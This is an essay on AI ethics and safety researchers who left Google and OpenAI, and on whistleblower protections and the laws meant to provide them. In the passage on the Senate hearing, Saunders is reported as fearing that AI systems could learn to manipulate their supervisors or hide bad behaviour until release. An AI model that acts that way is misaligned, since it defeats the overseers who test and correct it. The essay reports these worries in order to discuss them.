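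Whistleblower laws forbid companies to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, usually breaches of the law. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" didn't accuse Google of breaking any law. It criticized training language models on unrepresentative text and using a great deal of electricity to do it, both of which are legal. So even a strong conventional whistleblower law probably wouldn't have protected Gebru for writing the paper, although this reasoning doesn't apply to her complaints about discrimination.

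Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, told VentureBeat that existing protections were "totally insufficient". She feared that companies would hire the most talented researchers and leave them "effectively muzzled". A federal commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had just recommended protection for workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*.

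California changed its law that year, but to address a different problem. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee, helped draft the Silenced No More Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2021, and it took effect the following January. An earlier California law had limited secret settlements in cases of sexual harassment and sex discrimination. The new act extended those limits to other kinds of harassment and discrimination, such as those based on race or disability. It also bars exit agreements that prevent former employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace.

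If the act had applied in 2020, Gebru could have signed an exit agreement and still told reporters that Google discriminated against Black women. But it wouldn't have let her reveal that an unreleased model had failed a safety test, unless she had reason to think the company was also breaking the law. The act covers how a company treats its workers, while most of what an AI ethicist learns at work is about how the company's products might affect other people.

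Contracts can also keep people quiet when nobody enforces them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London objected in November 2026 to a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which summarizes the Washington Post's reporting, adds that most of them had signed it when they were hired, and that dozens had discussed it in an internal group. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Staff want it to change the old contracts too. That seems reasonable, because an employee deciding whether to speak has to go by the contract's terms, and Google could later decide to enforce them.

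Under a law that protected anyone who exposed "harmful technology", an employee who had lost an ordinary argument about a product could take the company's secrets to a newspaper, and a court would then have to decide whether a legal product was harmful. Gebru suggested a possible solution in her 2022 interview, although she was talking about regulation in general. She wanted technology companies to have to prove that their products don't cause harm, as drug companies do. Under such a rule, hiding evidence of harm would be illegal, so an employee who exposed it would be reporting a violation.

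### Money from outside the industry

Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on December 2, 2021, exactly one year after Google cut off her account. Its first funders included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. She had expected many large technology companies to blacklist her, and she wanted a place where researchers could examine a proposed system and conclude that "this should not be built". In one of DAIR's first projects, Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a South African township, used satellite images to study how apartheid's segregation persists in the layout of the country's towns and cities.

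The ethics scholars thought industry money influenced universities and conferences as well. In the March 2021 letter, the Google employees complained that many professors also held posts at the company. They urged conferences to reject papers that corporate lawyers had edited and to refuse sponsorship from companies that retaliated against ethics researchers. The fairness conference that published the parrots paper had already suspended Google's sponsorship. That May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support underrepresented researchers, condemned both dismissals and questioned whether to keep taking Google's money.

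Gebru hasn't changed her mind since. In *Timnit Gebru*, a June 2026 Scientific American interview, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained that researchers neglect basic practices, such as keeping training data out of a model's tests. Asked what needed to change in American science, she said its incentives had to be "decoupled from corporations or the military", starting with funding. She praised Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds language revitalization tools and runs them on its own computing cluster.

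Foundations have interests too. They decide which subjects to support, and some of their money comes from technology fortunes. An aid worker in Widder's study said the donors behind one project mainly wanted to keep refugees in the Middle East and out of Europe, whatever the refugees needed. A research institute that depends on grants could learn to avoid subjects its donors dislike, much as Google's researchers learned to avoid naming Google's products. The best reply is that a foundation doesn't sell language models, so it has much less to lose from a paper that criticizes them, and an institute with several funders can risk annoying one.

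That reply doesn't deal with access to company information. Strubell's group, which was independent of Google, badly overestimated the emissions from Google's architecture search because it couldn't see how Google had run the search. Researchers can build useful tools with a small cluster like Te Hiku's, but they can't use it to find out what the largest companies put into their models. Outside money lets researchers publish what they find, but to answer many of the questions in the parrots paper, they would also need companies to disclose their data and energy use.

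### Hinton's departure

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced that he had left Google after a decade. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google, and that it had "acted very responsibly". His main fear was that machines would become more intelligent than people and take control.

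A CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru and the others who had raised concerns earlier. He replied that their concerns were different from his and not "as existentially serious". He added that it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first. Hinton was 75, famous and ready to retire. Several of the engineers in Widder's study could speak up only because they had savings or nobody to support.

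Mitchell told the Associated Press that she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out while he had power at Google, especially after Gebru's exit. She said discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women were already hurting people, and that it was a privilege to be able to skip over them and worry about something further off.

Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize the 2018 walkout at Google, was harsher. She said the company told her to "abandon" her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay, according to the AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*. In an interview with Fast Company, she called Hinton's warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who hadn't shown up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. She also objected to how he ranked the dangers, because present harms can be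 existential for the people who suffer them.

Hinton's defense only partly answered Mitchell and Whittaker, who were complaining about his silence over their treatment. He said he had only recently come to believe that machines might soon outthink people, so he hadn't been hiding that fear in 2020. But he could have objected when Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper about her worries over language models, even if he didn't share them, and he would have risked far less than she did.

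## The OpenAI departures of 2024 and the comparison with Google

On May 14, 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Three days later Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities until they "reached a breaking point". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, add that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding its work into other research.

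OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike that weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" and that they remained committed to doing it. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Two less senior researchers had already left, William Saunders of Leike's team in February and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, in April.

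### The exit agreement

On the day Leike posted his criticism, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the contract OpenAI gave departing employees (quoted in Willison, 2024). It barred them from criticizing OpenAI for life, and even from admitting that the contract existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the shares or similar rights they had already earned).

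Companies often offer departing staff extra money for a promise not to criticize them, and those who refuse lose only the extra. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already worked for. Kokotajlo refused to sign anyway. Time puts his equity at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He was still bound by the confidentiality promise he had made when he joined, so his refusal left him free to criticize OpenAI but not to reveal what he had learned inside it.

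Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause, Getahun reports. The second claim soon became harder to believe, when leaked documents showed, according to Gizmodo, that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the threat. The signatures don't prove that he lied, since executives sometimes sign things they haven't read closely. However, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices.

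On May 23, within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticism, apologized, and dropped the ban from future exit contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It kept the ban where the company had also agreed not to criticize the employee. It also said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo apparently kept his, though he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign.

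One former employee noticed that OpenAI's release had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and had to ask the company for permission to say so publicly.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. None of the four who still worked at OpenAI gave their names. In the letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

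- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns publicly too, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

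The letter's fourth principle requires the most of a company, because an employee could decide too quickly that the other channels had failed. To limit this risk, the signatories accepted that staff should go through an anonymous process first, but only once an adequate one existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. But board members and OpenAI's safety leaders ran that committee, so it wasn't the independent body the signatories had asked for.

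The letter doesn't name Gebru or Mitchell, but its signatories acknowledge that they are "not the first to encounter or speak about these issues" and mention a history of retaliation across the industry. It lists the "further entrenchment of existing inequalities" among the risks of AI, alongside human extinction. By that definition, its principles would have protected much of the parrots paper, but not clearly Gebru's complaints about how Google treated its staff.

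Mitchell supported the letter but didn't think voluntary promises were enough. In an interview reprinted in Creative Collaboration's *Ex-OpenAI staff call for “right to warn” about AI risks without retaliation* (2024), she said the law had to change because it favored large companies over workers. She said that in theory companies can't legally punish whistleblowers, but in practice it seems they can. A worker who has lost her income has to prove retaliation by a company with a large legal team, and may have to give up her career and her mental health to do it.

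### Mitchell and Saunders at the Senate

That September, Mitchell and Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. In her written testimony, Mitchell argued that at-will employment, US employers' usual freedom to dismiss staff, makes whistleblower protections "virtually meaningless". A company can blame a critic's dismissal on a reorganization or a minor breach of the rules, and the worker then has to prove the real motive, often from records that the company holds.

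Mitchell said she was speaking only as far as she understood the law, and "virtually meaningless" is too strong, since workers sometimes win retaliation cases. But she had good reason to worry about employers disguising their motives. She didn't mention her own dismissal, for which Google cited file transfers while her lawyers pointed to her complaints about discrimination.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records the witnesses' answers. Mitchell said she had to work out for herself when whistleblowing would break a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids someone to reveal certain information. She described the position of a person thinking of speaking out as "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". She wanted an agency that workers could call with a hypothetical question, and thought companies might have to explain whistleblowing to new employees. In her written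 testimony she compared this to finance, where workers can take their concerns to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Senator Richard Blumenthal read out part of Leike's resignation thread and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Mitchell did, and said that companies like to be able to tell senators they have responsible AI teams, but usually leave those teams "out of the room" when they make critical decisions. Google had done this to her own team in 2020, when it held a meeting on language models without them. Saunders described something similar at OpenAI, where the company would promise customers a release date and then decide how much safety work it could fit in before then.

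Mitchell and Harris also explained why such teams stay weak even when nobody sets out to silence them. Companies promote people for results they can show, and nobody can show a scandal that didn't happen. Harris remembered someone at Facebook telling him they never joined teams like his for that reason. Mitchell said people who work on safety or ethics therefore tend to stay in junior positions, where they can't change the company much.

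The hearing gave some support to Mitchell's view that present and long-term harms need largely the same solutions. Harris, who worked on bias and election deepfakes, said he had attended conferences full of people trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity and found almost no disagreement with them about policy. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) likewise expected the witnesses to find common ground despite their different worries. He asked for outside testing, transparency rules and legal protection for whistleblowers, and Mitchell wanted versions of all three.

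Mitchell and Saunders disagreed more about the technology itself. Mitchell's main technical proposal was to study how training data shapes what a model does. Saunders was afraid of systems that learn to manipulate their human supervisors, or to hide bad behavior until a company releases them. Inspecting the original data might not reveal this problem, because a system could learn such behavior when supervisors reward it for appearing to do well. They also disagreed about the goal. Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more. Mitchell said she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for a machine, and suggested building systems for specific tasks instead.

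### How the cases compare

The journalist Casey Newton compared Mitchell's case with those of the OpenAI researchers, which Mitchell didn't do in her testimony. His Platformer article, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, describes a pattern at several technology companies. A company hires idealists to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their resources. Some of them go public, and the company breaks up their team while announcing that its work is now everyone's job. Newton thought Google had followed "a slightly different version" of this after Gebru's exit. Google reorganized the Ethical AI team under a new leader, while OpenAI dissolved Superalignment.

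The clearest difference is how people left. Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders resigned, whereas Google dismissed Mitchell and ended Gebru's employment before she had agreed to a date. People who resign can prepare and decide when to speak, but they have a weaker legal claim because the company hasn't punished them by dismissing them. One OpenAI departure was more like Mitchell's. In April 2024 the company reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, for leaking information. In both cases the company's stated reason was how the employee had handled information, which outsiders can't easily check.

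The companies also used different means to keep people quiet. Google's managers tried to stop a paper before publication, while OpenAI's contract applied after people had left. The contract reached further, since it covered any criticism for life, whereas Gebru could publish the parrots paper once she had left Google. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had also discouraged its researchers from publishing on the risks of advanced AI. According to Fortune (2024), Altman had berated Toner, while she was on OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company. That paper was about safety rather than bias, but the complaint was much like Google's, that an insider had made the company look bad.

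Gebru and Mitchell mostly warned about harms that people could already observe, such as biased software and the energy used in training. Leike and Saunders worried mainly about systems that didn't exist yet. That made their warnings easier to dismiss as speculation, though it would be unreasonable to require proof of a catastrophe before anyone could warn about one. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, doesn't fit this division. She resigned a few hours before she heard about Sutskever's and Leike's resignations. Business Insider quotes her as sharing their concerns and adding others, including documentation, accountability and the effects of AI on "inequality, rights, and the environment". Most of these additions resemble concerns in the parrots paper. She also warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by trying to "sow division" among them (Fortune, 2024).

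The public reacted strongly to both cases, but in different ways. Thousands of people signed the petition for Gebru. About a week after her exit, Pichai apologized for the doubts it had raised among employees, but he didn't say that Google had treated her wrongly, and the company never published its review. OpenAI's critics had far fewer signatures but got a concrete change in six days. The exit contract was probably the reason. It threatened the savings of nearly everyone at the company, whatever they thought about AI risk, and OpenAI had no good public defense of it. Gebru's supporters were asking Google to admit that it had treated one person unfairly, and many of its managers plainly disagreed. The OpenAI researchers also had famous allies, including Hinton, who endorsed their letter but had not publicly supported Gebru when it could have helped her.

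Gebru was much more specific than the first people to leave OpenAI. Within two weeks she had named executives, described meetings and quoted emails, so Google had to answer particular claims. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, but declined to give details, saying he wasn't sure what he wanted to say and was a little afraid of media attention. Saunders at first answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. Newton complained that even after the June letter, Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation in the press. Kokotajlo had said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

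Newton was right that the public had little to go on, but confidentiality agreements explain some of the vagueness, and more specific details came out later. Toner told the Senate, citing press reports, that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Saunders testified under oath that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

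Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned later, in March 2026, over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as writing that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. Because OpenAI had already announced the agreement, she could say exactly what she objected to without revealing secrets.

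### Allies and doubters

Mitchell kept working with people from OpenAI. In 2025 she signed an open letter about the company's restructuring plan, along with more than 30 others, including nine former OpenAI employees. According to Fortune, they urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene because the plan would free the company from its nonprofit parent's control. Hinton also signed, two years after Mitchell had criticized his silence over Gebru. The letter defended OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone. Mitchell had told the Senate that pursuing such a system might be "inherently problematic". She could still sign the letter, because people who distrust the goal have even more reason to want outside oversight of the company pursuing it.

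Gebru has been much less willing to join forces. In 2026 she called talk of existential risk self-serving. Critics who share this view point out that a company warning of an all-powerful product is also advertising that product, and that fear of future AI can draw attention and money away from people AI is harming now.

Safety researchers reply that the fear is sincere. Toner told the Senate that outsiders often treat human-level AI as "science fiction or marketing", while many people inside the companies seriously expect to build it and some think it could kill everyone. In September 2026 the researcher Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He wrote in his resignation post that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios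 he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

Coxon wasn't replying to Gebru, but his case and Kokotajlo's both count against the simplest version of her charge, because neither man's choice made financial sense as a way to promote his employer. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, though, and one person's sincerity is little evidence of why companies repeat the same warnings. It also doesn't show that the warnings are correct, or that they leave enough attention for present harms. Krueger's position seems better than either side's: a company can exploit a real danger for publicity, and its critics lose influence if they fight over which danger counts as real.

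### Whistleblower law since 2024

The gap in the law that left Gebru's paper unprotected also affected the OpenAI researchers, because much of what worried them also broke no law. Toner told the Senate that someone at an AI company would have to guess whether a safety problem was enough of a financial issue for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect them. Saunders wanted protection for anyone who reports a serious risk to society, whether or not the company has broken a law.

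California adopted part of that idea in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the largest AI models and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

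SB 53 wouldn't have protected Gebru's paper. Bias and carbon emissions don't meet its definition of catastrophe, and she wanted to publish research rather than report to an official. It also wouldn't have covered Mitchell's evidence of discrimination, which falls under employment law. Saunders would have had a better case if he had reported a danger on that scale while he was at OpenAI. Leike's job probably would have qualified him too, but a thread on X isn't a report to the attorney general. For the same reason, SB 53 wouldn't have voided most of OpenAI's exit agreement. It stops a developer from using a contract to block protected reports, but Kokotajlo wanted to keep his right to criticize the company in public.

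The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, is broader. As introduced, it would protect workers who report AI-related violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let foreigners steal advanced AI, which is close to what Saunders described. Because it sets no minimum number of deaths, it could help an ethics researcher who reported that a translation system was getting people arrested. It wouldn't have covered a general paper on the risks of language models, and like SB 53 it would protect reports to officials and managers, not statements to the press.

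Neither measure abolishes at-will employment, but SB 53 addresses Mitchell's complaint that companies can easily disguise retaliation. A worker who sues has to show only that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report.
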